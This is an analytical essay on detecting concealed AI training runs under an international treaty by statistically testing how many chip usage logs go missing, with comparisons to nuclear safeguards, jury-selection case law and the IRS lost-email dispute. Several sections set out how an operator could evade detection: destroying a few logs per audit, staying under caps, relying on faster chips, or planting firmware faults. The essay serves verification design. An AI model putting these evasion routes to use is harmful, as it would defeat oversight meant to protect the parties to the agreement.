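Most of the calculations for the hypothetical site have used a 1% false alarm rate, but the mathematics doesn't determine the right rate. The parties have to choose it, and the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. A false alarm hurts an honest operator, who may have to reveal commercial secrets or switch off clusters during an investigation, and it makes the next alarm less believable. A missed concealment doesn't hurt the operator, but it hurts the other parties to the agreement, who keep obeying limits that a rival is breaking, and anyone the forbidden model later harms.

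The next table shows the trade for the hypothetical site if chips fail independently and the inspector knows the benign rate.

| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Chance of catching 24 destroyed logs | Destroyed logs needed for a 95% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3.9% | 98% | 22 |
| 56 | 0.97% | 91% | 26 |
| 62 | 0.08% | 65% | 32 |
| 66 | 0.01% | 40% | 36 |

Raising the threshold from 56 to 62 would prevent about nine false alarms in every 1,000 audits of honest operators. But an operator who destroyed 24 logs would then escape detection 35% of the time instead of 9%.

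The parties can set more than one threshold. A count of 52 could trigger a written request for an explanation, and a count of 62 could trigger a visit with laboratory tests. With quarterly audits, an honest site would get a request about once every six years, which seems tolerable, and would almost never get a visit.

### Which training runs would stand out

An agreement will probably set its limit in operations, so the inspector needs to convert that limit into a number of destroyed logs. At Shavit's peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 performs about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Dividing the size of a run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to complete it in 90 days. To hide the run, the operator would have to destroy the logs of nearly all of those chips.

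We can use the limits in a draft treaty to decide which sizes of training run matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, banning further training of existing models above 10²³, and requiring approval for any run above 10²². The table gives the chance of an alarm at the hypothetical site, with every alarm threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

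| Operations in 90 days | Chips | Independent failures (alarm at 56) | Half of losses in whole servers (alarm at 77) | Benign rate 30% uncertain (alarm at 78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 10²³ | 13 | 34% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 × 10²³ | 26 | 96% | 21% | 19% |
| 10²⁴ | 129 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A run of 10²⁴ operations would trigger the alarm under all three assumptions, because its 129 destroyed logs alone exceed every threshold. A run of 10²³ operations would probably go undetected even under the assumption most favorable to detection. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the run has to be about 2 × 10²³ operations if failures are independent, and about 4.5 × 10²³ if they are grouped or the rate is uncertain.

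This result depends on the size of the site. At the site with 200,000 chips, 30% uncertainty in the benign rate puts the threshold at about 740 missing logs. An operator there could destroy 340 logs, enough to hide 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and have only about an even chance of setting off the alarm. Hiding the banned run of 10²⁴ operations would set it off about one time in 20.

Real training doesn't use a chip's full speed. At half utilization, every run needs twice as many chips, so a run of 10²³ operations would move down to the row with 26. But developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. Scher and colleagues assume both half utilization and 8-bit training, and their estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations implies almost exactly Shavit's rate.

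Newer chips make concealment easier. Shavit considers a chip from a few years ahead that is three times as fast as an H100, so that a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 43 chips. The alarm would still almost certainly sound if failures were independent, but it would sound only about two times in three if failures were grouped or their rate was uncertain. Better algorithms also make concealment easier, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The limit in the agreement would therefore have to fall over time, and runs just above it would become harder to detect by counting missing logs.

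Runs that only slightly exceed the limit are also harder to catch. Snapshots from before a run reaches the limit aren't incriminating, so Shavit offers a guarantee only for runs of at least twice the limit. Going 10% over a limit of 10²⁴ operations takes another 10²³, which 13 fresh chips could perform in 90 days. The operator might need to destroy only those 13 chips' logs.

Destroying chips is at least expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so destroying 129 would cost about $4 million and destroying 12,900 about $400 million. The smaller sum wouldn't deter a government or a large company.

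### A hundred sites, four times a year

A 1% false alarm rate per test leads to frequent false alarms when an inspector audits many sites repeatedly. Quarterly audits of 100 honest sites involve 400 tests a year and produce about four false alarms on average. The chance of a year with none is about 2%. Even a single honest site has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

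The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the year's 400 tests, which allows each test a false alarm rate of 0.0125%. For a site that expects 40 missing logs, the threshold rises to 66. The hypothetical site's count of 64 would then pass, despite its p-value of 0.0003. This threshold is reasonable if an alarm leads straight to sanctions, but too strict if an alarm only leads to a phone call.

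False discovery control is a compromise that limits the share of flagged sites that are honest, rather than the chance of flagging any honest site. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that grows with its rank. For 100 sites and a false discovery rate of 10%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. The inspector finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that site and every site with a smaller p-value.

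Suppose the five lowest p-values in one quarter are 0.0003, 0.0008, 0.0025, 0.012 and 0.02. The third is within its limit of 0.003, but the fourth and fifth exceed theirs, so the inspector flags three sites. If the tests are independent, on average at most a tenth of the sites flagged this way will be honest. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would flag only the first two sites.

The procedure suits an inspector deciding where to send limited staff. It is harder to defend as grounds for an accusation, because a site's result depends on the results at other sites. If the first two sites had reported ordinary counts, the third site's p-value of 0.0025 would have been the lowest, so its limit would have been 0.001 and the inspector would have taken no action.

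Neither remedy helps much if the same mistake affects every test. Suppose the inspector applies a benign rate of 40 missing logs to all 100 sites, but honest sites actually lose 48 on average. An alarm threshold of 56 would then produce about 56 false alarms a year instead of four. The Bonferroni threshold of 66 would produce three a year instead of the expected one every 24 years. If alarms occur at many unrelated operators around the same time, the inspector should therefore suspect the benign rate first.

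### Small excesses that repeat

Repeated audits can also help the inspector. An operator who destroys only eight logs in each audit period hides about 6 × 10²² operations each time and would need four years to hide 10²⁴. With an alarm threshold of 56, each audit has a 12% chance of raising an alarm, so detection would take about two years on average. The test evaluates each audit separately and doesn't use evidence from earlier ones.

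A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) keeps that evidence. After each audit, the inspector takes the count, subtracts a reference value, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero, so a long run of good audits can't build up credit for later destruction. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit. In the notation of Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, the total after audit *i* is

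*P*ᵢ = max(0, *P*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ − *k*)

where *x* is the excess over the expected value and *σ* is its standard deviation. The best *k* for detecting a steady excess is half that excess, measured in standard deviations. To catch eight extra losses where 40 are expected, the reference value is therefore 44.

With a limit of 16, an honest site would set off the chart about once every 100 audits, which is about as often as the single test. A possible run of audits for the operator who destroys eight logs each time looks like this:

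| Audit | Missing logs | Count minus 44 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 39 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 51 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 47 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 45 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 53 | 9 | 20 (alarm) |

No single count reaches 56, but the chart raises an alarm in the sixth audit. On average, the chart would need four or five audits to detect this operator, about half as many as the single test.

A simpler way to combine audits is to test the whole year's total. The site would expect 160 missing logs, and the alarm threshold for a 1% false alarm rate would be 191. An operator who destroyed eight logs a quarter would set off the alarm 54% of the time. Four quarterly tests would catch the same operator only 40% of the time, with nearly four times the chance of a false alarm. But if the operator destroyed all 32 logs in one quarter, that quarter's test would almost certainly catch it, while the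 annual test would still have a 54% chance. Burr and colleagues describe the same trade-off in nuclear accounting, where frequent tests are better for detecting abrupt theft and annual tests are better for slow theft. They suggest running two CUSUMs, one tuned to each kind of theft.

A CUSUM has the weakness of accumulating any error in the agreed benign rate along with the evidence. If the site's true benign rate were 10% above the agreed one, the site would lose 44 logs on average, and the chart would raise a false alarm about every three years instead of every 25. The parties would need to update the agreed rate as the chips age.

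### How nuclear inspectors test for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have used statistics of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines *material unaccounted for* as

MUF = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 520 kg and ends with 78 kg has 2 kg unaccounted for. Some discrepancy is normal when a plant handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors combine the measurement errors into a standard error for the whole balance, called σ_MUF, and compare the discrepancy with it.

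Burr and colleagues say the alarm threshold is usually between two and three standard errors. They also work through a test with a 5% false alarm rate, where the threshold is 1.65 standard errors and a loss must reach 3.3 standard errors to have a 95% chance of detection. A loss of 1.65 standard errors would go undetected half the time, because it only raises the average result to the threshold. Doubling the loss raises 95% of results above the threshold.

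A common goal is a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. That requires a standard error of at most 2.4 kg. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, so a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have a standard error of about 80 kg. The loss would have to be about 264 kg, or 33 times the goal, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Burr and colleagues accept that large plants typically can't meet the goal over a year. Very large data centers pose the same problem when the benign rate is uncertain.

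Critics have emphasized this gap. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argued that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month without detection. He also noted that the IAEA's advisers had offered the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that Marvin Miller of MIT had reached a similar conclusion in 1990 and blamed political as well as technical obstacles.

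The overall record of nuclear inspections is better than this suggests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nonproliferation system. The weaker system before it repeatedly missed secret facilities, which accounting at declared plants could not have revealed. We can't judge from that record how well the accounting test works, because much of the success came from cameras, seals and intelligence agencies, but it does suggest that an imperfect count can still be useful alongside other checks.

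Inspectors usually have to estimate their measurement error from a few past inspections. In an example with ten measurements from each of three inspections, Burr and colleagues found that an alarm threshold of 1.65 estimated standard errors had only a 38% chance of keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Raising that chance to 99% required a threshold of 2.94. A usage-log inspector with a small reference site faces the same choice between a higher threshold and a false alarm rate that may be well above the intended one.

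### The "two or three standard deviations" guide

Courts have also had to decide when a count is too far from chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether officials in Hidalgo County, Texas, had kept Mexican-Americans off grand juries. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so random selection would have put about 688 of them among the 870 people summoned over 11 years, but the actual number was 339. Using the binomial distribution, the Court calculated a standard deviation of about 12, which made the shortfall about 29 standard deviations.

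A footnote added, as a general guide, that in large samples a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The choice between two and three made no difference to a case with a gap of 29 standard deviations, but it matters a good deal for an inspector. At the hypothetical site, an alarm set at more than two standard deviations above the expected 40 missing logs would require at least 53, and one set at more than three would require at least 59. Across 400 honest audits a year, the first rule would give about 11 false alarms and the second about one.

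The guide also does not specify how to calculate the standard deviation. The hypothetical site's 64 missing logs are 3.8 standard deviations above the expected 40 if chips fail independently, but 1.8 if half the losses come from whole servers failing at once, or if the benign rate is uncertain by 30%. Inspectors have to estimate that rate because no census records benign log losses, while the Court could take its 79.1% from a census.

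Two other parts of the Court's reasoning seem more useful than the guide itself. The Court checked whether the gap remained under less favorable assumptions. Counting only adults over 25 with some schooling lowered the Mexican-American share to 65%, and the chance of so large a gap was still below 1 in 10⁵⁰. An inspector can similarly test the number of missing logs against the highest plausible benign rate. The Court also treated the statistics as enough to shift the burden to Texas, which then had to show how its officials had chosen the jurors. Texas lost because it offered no such evidence.

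Later cases were less clear-cut. In *Boykins v. Maggio*, the gaps were 1.56 standard deviations for the people summoned and two for the jurors who served, where the guide gives no clear answer. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), the judges found that one year's figures were too few to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, so they considered seven years together. An inspector would pool small quarterly audits for the same reason.

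### Should an agreement forgive any missing logs?

An agreement could refuse to excuse any losses, rather than setting a number to excuse. The IAEA does something similar for nuclear material in countable units, such as fuel assemblies, where the material unaccounted for should be zero and inspectors investigate any other figure. They expect discrepancies only with loose material. Chips are also countable, so the strict approach is appealing.

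Scher and colleagues apply this rule to hardware. Under their draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until an international body certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. The best argument for treating missing logs the same way is that operators would have no allowance to exploit. The rule would also cover runs that no test of totals could detect, such as one just over the draft's 10²² threshold, which needs only two chips. And operators would have a strong reason to keep copies of their logs on a trusted server, which would prevent most losses.

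However, if zero tolerance were used to define guilt, a hundred honest sites like the hypothetical one would together be guilty of 16,000 violations a year. Shavit also warns, based on the history of arms control, that very stringent verification may reduce compliance.

It makes more sense as a duty to investigate. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 16,000 dead chips would occupy 16 inspectors. If a dead chip took ten times as long to examine as a working one, the work would require 160 inspectors. That is a large staff but not an impossible one, since the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

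A cap is the other simple option. The parties could agree that a site of this size may lose at most 60 logs in an audit, for whatever reason, much as they would agree on an acceptable rate of equipment faults under Cankaya's draft. Exceeding the cap would be a breach in itself, so nobody would have to prove intent or argue about p-values. Operators could stay below it by buying better hardware or backing up their logs. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits are common in treaties because they prevent disputes about interpretation, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974.

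But a cap lets an operator hide deliberate deletions in the unused part of the allowance. If its chips lost only 20 logs, the operator could destroy another 40, enough for a run of 3 × 10²³ operations, without exceeding a cap of 60. The air quality monitor in Jersey City stayed within a cap of this kind even though it stopped reporting around pollution alerts. The parties would also need the same statistics to choose the cap. An honest site that expected 40 losses would exceed 60 in only about one audit in 800, but in about one in 13 if the benign loss rate were 30% uncertain.

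A statistical test can adjust the allowance to the age, number and type of a site's chips, and can use where and when the losses happened as well as how many there were. But it depends on the benign rate, which nobody has yet measured. Until someone measures it, a strict duty to produce and examine every dead chip seems the better foundation, with the test deciding which sites get the most attention. The parties could also set a cap well above the normal range that no operator may exceed, whatever the explanation. Once reference sites had supplied a few years of data, the parties could rely more on the test and examine only a sample of the dead chips.

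## What a statistically significant excess proves

The hypothetical site's 64 missing logs have a p-value of 0.0003 if chips fail independently and the inspector knows the benign rate. With reasonable assumptions, the probability that the operator is innocent could be more than a thousand times higher than this p-value, which does not measure that probability.

*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), guidance from the American Statistical Association, warns against this reading. Stark (2016) explains that a small p-value means either that the explanation being tested is wrong or that something unlikely happened. In an audit, that explanation is that nobody destroyed any logs, the expected count really is 40, and chips fail independently. A small p-value is evidence against the combination, but the inspector can't tell from it which part is wrong.

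### From an alarm to a probability

To work out how likely a flagged site is to be concealing a forbidden run, the inspector also needs to know how common concealment is and how often the test detects it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sites are concealing a run, and that the test flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 concealing sites and 99 of the others, so the chance that a flagged site is concealing a run is 90/189, or about 48%.

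This is an example of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

*odds of concealment after an alarm = odds before × (power / false alarm rate)*

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, and the alarm multiplies them by 90. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the starting odds, called the prior odds.

| Sites that conceal | Chance of concealment after one alarm | After a second, independent alarm of the same quality |
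|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |

Nobody has the data to estimate the prior, and rival states would probably disagree about it. The inspector could therefore report the multiplier and let each party apply it to its own prior.

The exact count is more informative than the fact that it passed a threshold. Suppose a concealing operator is equally likely to have destroyed any number of logs from 1 to 100. A count of exactly 64 is then about 88 times as probable at a concealing site as at an honest one. If one site in 100 conceals, the chance of concealment is only 47%, despite the p-value of 0.0003. With 30% uncertainty in the benign rate, that ratio falls from 88 to 1.6 and the chance of concealment is below 2%, because an honest site could easily lose 64 logs.

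The second alarm in the table is strong evidence only because it is independent of the first. Two tests on the same losses usually aren't independent. For example, the inspector might test the site's total losses, then test the losses among chips active in a suspected period against their own expected count. Those chips' losses are part of the total, and both tests use the same benign rate, so one bad batch or one wrong rate could trigger both alarms.

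If an honest site that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, and a concealing site has a 90% chance, a second failure multiplies the odds of concealment by 1.8, rather than by 90 as it would if the tests were independent. The probability of concealment rises from 48% to only 62%. A test that compares how losses divide between active and inactive chips is closer to independent of the first, since it doesn't use the benign rate, but a fault that hit one job's servers could still affect both results. A power record that revealed undeclared work would be better evidence, because chip failures don't normally produce such a record.

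### The tax agency's lost emails

The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. The figure of 1 in 342 million at Lucia de Berk's trial was easy to misread in this way. A member of Congress openly made this mistake in a dispute about failed hard drives at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

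Congressional committees were investigating whether the IRS had singled out conservative groups that applied for tax-exempt status. They wanted the emails of Lois Lerner, who had run the division responsible for those applications. In June 2014, the IRS said it couldn't produce some of them because her hard drive had crashed in 2011.

In *IRS Hard Drive Crash*, a speech to the House of Representatives, DeSantis presented a calculation by his colleague Thomas Massie. Massie put the chance of a drive crashing on any given day at 0.01%, so the chance of a crash in the ten days after a congressional request was 1 in 1,000. Only a tenth of crashes made the data unrecoverable, which reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000. DeSantis described this as the odds that the IRS was telling the truth.

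The 1 in 10,000 figure is the chance of such a loss if nobody interfered with the drive. To judge whether the drive was sabotaged, we also need to know how often an official in that position would wreck one. If one in 1,000 would do so in those ten days, sabotage would be about ten times as likely as an accident, but if only one in 100,000 would, it would be about a tenth as likely.

The calculation also has a selection problem, because it was made for a crash that people had already noticed. In *Written Testimony of John A. Koskinen* (2014), the IRS commissioner said the agency was searching the emails of 83 employees. Reviewers found the gap because the dates of Lerner's emails were unevenly distributed, and Koskinen only later asked staff to check the other 82 people for crashes. At Massie's rates, there is a 0.8% chance that at least one of 83 people would lose data in a given ten-day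 period. If a loss after any of ten dates would have looked equally suspicious, the chance is about 8%. Ten is an invented number, and counting all 83 people is too generous to the IRS, since Lerner was the central figure. But the true probability is probably well above 1 in 10,000.

Another argument compared crash rates. At a July 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *An Update on the IRS Response to It's Targeting Scandal* (2014), Koskinen said that the agency had already had more than 2,000 crashes that year, which Representative Mark Meadows calculated was 2.2% of the staff. A recent interview had suggested that 16 to 18 of the roughly 80 people under investigation had also had crashes. If so, their rate was ten times as high. Koskinen cited industry failure rates of 2% to 5% for computers under warranty and 10% to 15% for older ones. He couldn't confirm the number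 of crashes, but agreed that a tenfold excess would be an anomaly.

The two rates covered very different lengths of time, and correcting for this removes most of the tenfold excess. According to The Hill's *IRS says five more staffers lost emails*, the agency checked for problems over four and a half years, from September 2009 to February 2014, and found that 18 of the 82 other employees had had computer problems and that five of those had probably lost emails. If the 2,000 crashes had happened since January, the same rate would give about 14 or 15 crashes among 82 people over the whole period, so 18 would be unremarkable. If they had happened since the start of the federal fiscal year in October, about ten would be expected, and the p-value for 18 would be 0.01.

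The agency's own comparison was also flawed. It told Congress that the number of employees who had lost emails was roughly in line with a 5% to 6% failure rate for new equipment. Five out of 82 is 6%, but a failed drive doesn't always lose data, and a failure rate means little without the time period it covers.

The share of crashes that destroy data, the equivalent of the log-loss fraction, was unknown. Sullivan and Gillum (2014) reported in *Congress questions IRS over lost emails* that the IRS wouldn't say how often its computers failed and lost data. If the share was one in ten, as Massie assumed, 14 or 15 crashes should have caused about 1.5 losses, and five losses would have a p-value of about 0.02. If it was three in ten, five losses would be ordinary.

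### What the inspector general found

Physical evidence mattered more than better arithmetic, which couldn't have settled what happened to Lerner's drive. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, J. Russell George, and his deputy described their investigation at a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *IRS* (2015). Their team had interviewed more than 118 witnesses and found no evidence of sabotage. But they couldn't examine the drive, because a recycling facility had probably shredded it in April 2012. They also couldn't check who had entered Lerner's office before the crash, because the IRS kept its door records for only a year.

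WGBH's *More Details Surface on Missing IRS Hard Drive* (2014) reported that an IRS forensic analyst had opened the drive in 2011 and found circular scoring on the disk. Americans for Tax Reform's *Inspector General*, an article by an advocacy group, quotes the inspector general's testimony that a technician thought an impact had probably caused the crash. This evidence doesn't show whether the damage was deliberate, since dropping a laptop could do the same damage as hitting it on purpose.

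The investigation also found that in March 2014 IRS employees had erased 422 backup tapes that probably contained some of Lerner's emails. This was a month after the agency had noticed the gap, and ten months after its technology chief had ordered staff to stop destroying such records. Despite the timing, the investigators found no evidence of intent. The employees involved hadn't known about, understood or followed the order, and they had erased other tapes before and after.

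A Treasury security center kept a separate log of every email that entered or left the IRS. The investigators compared this log with the emails already produced and estimated that 23,000 to 24,000 were still missing. They recovered more than 1,000 others, mostly from backup tapes that the IRS hadn't searched.

The dispute continued after the inspector general reported these findings in June 2015. A year later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 114-635* accused Koskinen of making false and misleading statements and the IRS of making no effort to recover Lerner's email archive. In a September 2016 letter, George (2016) confirmed that the finding of no evidence of an order to destroy or hide information had not changed.

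### Innocent causes of a real excess

Even if more logs are missing than the agreed benign rate can explain, the cause may be innocent. The next table lists the main innocent causes and what would distinguish each from concealment.

| Possible benign cause | Finding that would support it | Finding that would point towards concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware fault | Test chips with the same firmware lose their logs in a laboratory, whatever they have computed | The fault erases logs only after a command from the operator |
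| Bad batch | The same batch fails at other sites, with the same defective part | The dead chips come from many batches and share no defect |
| Power surge or coolant leak | Outside records show the event, and nearby equipment has matching damage | Only the accelerators are damaged |
| Heavy load | Equally demanding declared runs lose as many logs | Losses are much higher in one undeclared run |
| Faulty log reader | A second reader recovers the logs | The log memory has been cut or burned while the rest of the chip is intact |
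| Benign rate set too low | Unrelated sites with similar chips also lose more logs than expected | Comparable sites lose about as many logs as expected |

The findings in the last column vary in strength. A cut memory chip is strong evidence of deliberate damage, but normal losses at comparable sites only rule out one innocent explanation. An operator could also fake some innocent causes. For example, an operator able to alter the firmware might install a fault that erases every log on the site, including the harmless ones, so the inspector would need to know who wrote the firmware update and who approved it.

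Even proof that someone damaged the chips deliberately wouldn't show that they were used for a forbidden training run. A disgruntled employee might have wrecked them, or the operator might have been hiding a customer's data from a rival state. The damage would probably break the agreement anyway, but the inspector would need other evidence, such as a surviving log from the same job, to show what the chips had been used for.

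### What to check first

The inspector should begin with the cheapest checks, since they may explain the excess before anyone has to open a chip.

The first is a recount. A second person applies the registered rules to every chip without seeing the original classifications, and tries a different reader on each unreadable log. The recount might take a few days. At the hypothetical site, reclassifying nine chips would bring the count down to 55, just below the alarm threshold of 56.

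The inspector next compares the time of each chip's last heartbeat with repair tickets, power outages and firmware updates to look for losses with a common cause. This mostly takes staff time, but records that the operator controls deserve less weight.

The third step is to send a random sample of the dead chips with unreadable logs to a laboratory. The inspector has to choose the sample, because the operator would choose chips that had failed by accident. Suppose the operator destroyed 24 of the 64 and the laboratory recognizes deliberate damage half the time. A sample of ten chips then has about an 88% chance of revealing at least one case, and a sample of 20 about 99%. If the laboratory never mistakes ordinary damage for sabotage, finding nothing in ten chips would lower a 48% chance of concealment to about 10%. The sample should also include dead chips with readable logs as controls,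 and the laboratory shouldn't know which chips are the controls.

This step is possible only if the chips still exist. Lerner's drive was sent to a shredder ten months after it failed, before anyone outside the IRS had asked for it. Operators should therefore have to keep every failed chip until the inspector releases it.

The most demanding step is a new comparison with a reference site, which might mean monitoring similar chips for another 90 days or more. It is worth doing when the laboratory finds ordinary damage but the count is still unexplained, because the benign rate is then the most likely thing to be wrong. If a suitable reference site has already collected the data, the comparison takes little work and should come much earlier.

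### When the count is below the alarm

A count of missing logs below the alarm threshold doesn't prove that a site hid nothing. Suppose intelligence suggests a 50% chance that a site hid a run of 10²³ operations, which would require destroying 13 logs. The test would catch that run only 34% of the time, so a count below the threshold would lower the chance of concealment only from 50% to 40%.

The inspector can report an upper limit on the number of destroyed logs instead of reporting that the site passed. Suppose a site has 50 missing logs when 40 benign losses were expected. If the operator destroyed 21 of them, only 29 were benign losses. The chance of 29 or fewer benign losses is 4.3%, so the inspector can rule out 21 or more destroyed logs at 95% confidence and report an upper limit of 20.

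This simple method fails when the count is unusually low. At a site with 30 missing logs, it would rule out even one destroyed log. At a site with 25, it would rule out even zero, which makes no sense. Particle physicists have the same problem when they search for faint signals. One of their solutions is to divide the simple method's probability by the chance of a count at least as low as the observed one if there were no signal. If five of the 25 missing logs were destroyed, 20 were benign losses. The chance of 20 or fewer benign losses is 0.037%, and the chance of 25 or fewer is 0.76%. The ratio is 4.9%, so the inspector can rule out five or more destroyed logs but not four.

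The next table uses this corrected method.

| Missing logs found | Upper limit on destroyed logs if the benign rate is known | Upper limit if the benign rate is 30% uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 12 | 22 |
| 50 | 20 | 31 |
| 55 | 25 | 35 |

Even a site with exactly the expected 40 missing logs could have destroyed a dozen of them. The limits also don't mean there is a 95% chance the true number is lower. Calculating that probability would require a prior, as it does after an alarm.

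An upper limit is more useful when the inspector converts it into computation. At an H100's peak speed, 20 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, and 31 chips about 2.4 × 10²³. Both totals are well below the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but above its limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. The same audit could therefore reassure the inspector about the ban but leave open whether the lower limit was exceeded.

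The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe is stricter and doesn't use the benign rate. The inspector would treat all 50 chips with missing logs as unverified, which leaves up to 3.9 × 10²³ operations unaccounted for. The operator could lower that figure with evidence of what the chips were doing, or evidence that they couldn't have been used in a large run, for example because their network connections were too slow.

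Both limits cover only the chips on the register. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because an operator who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If secret data centers are easier to hide than destroyed logs, even an upper limit of zero would be weak evidence that the operator is complying.
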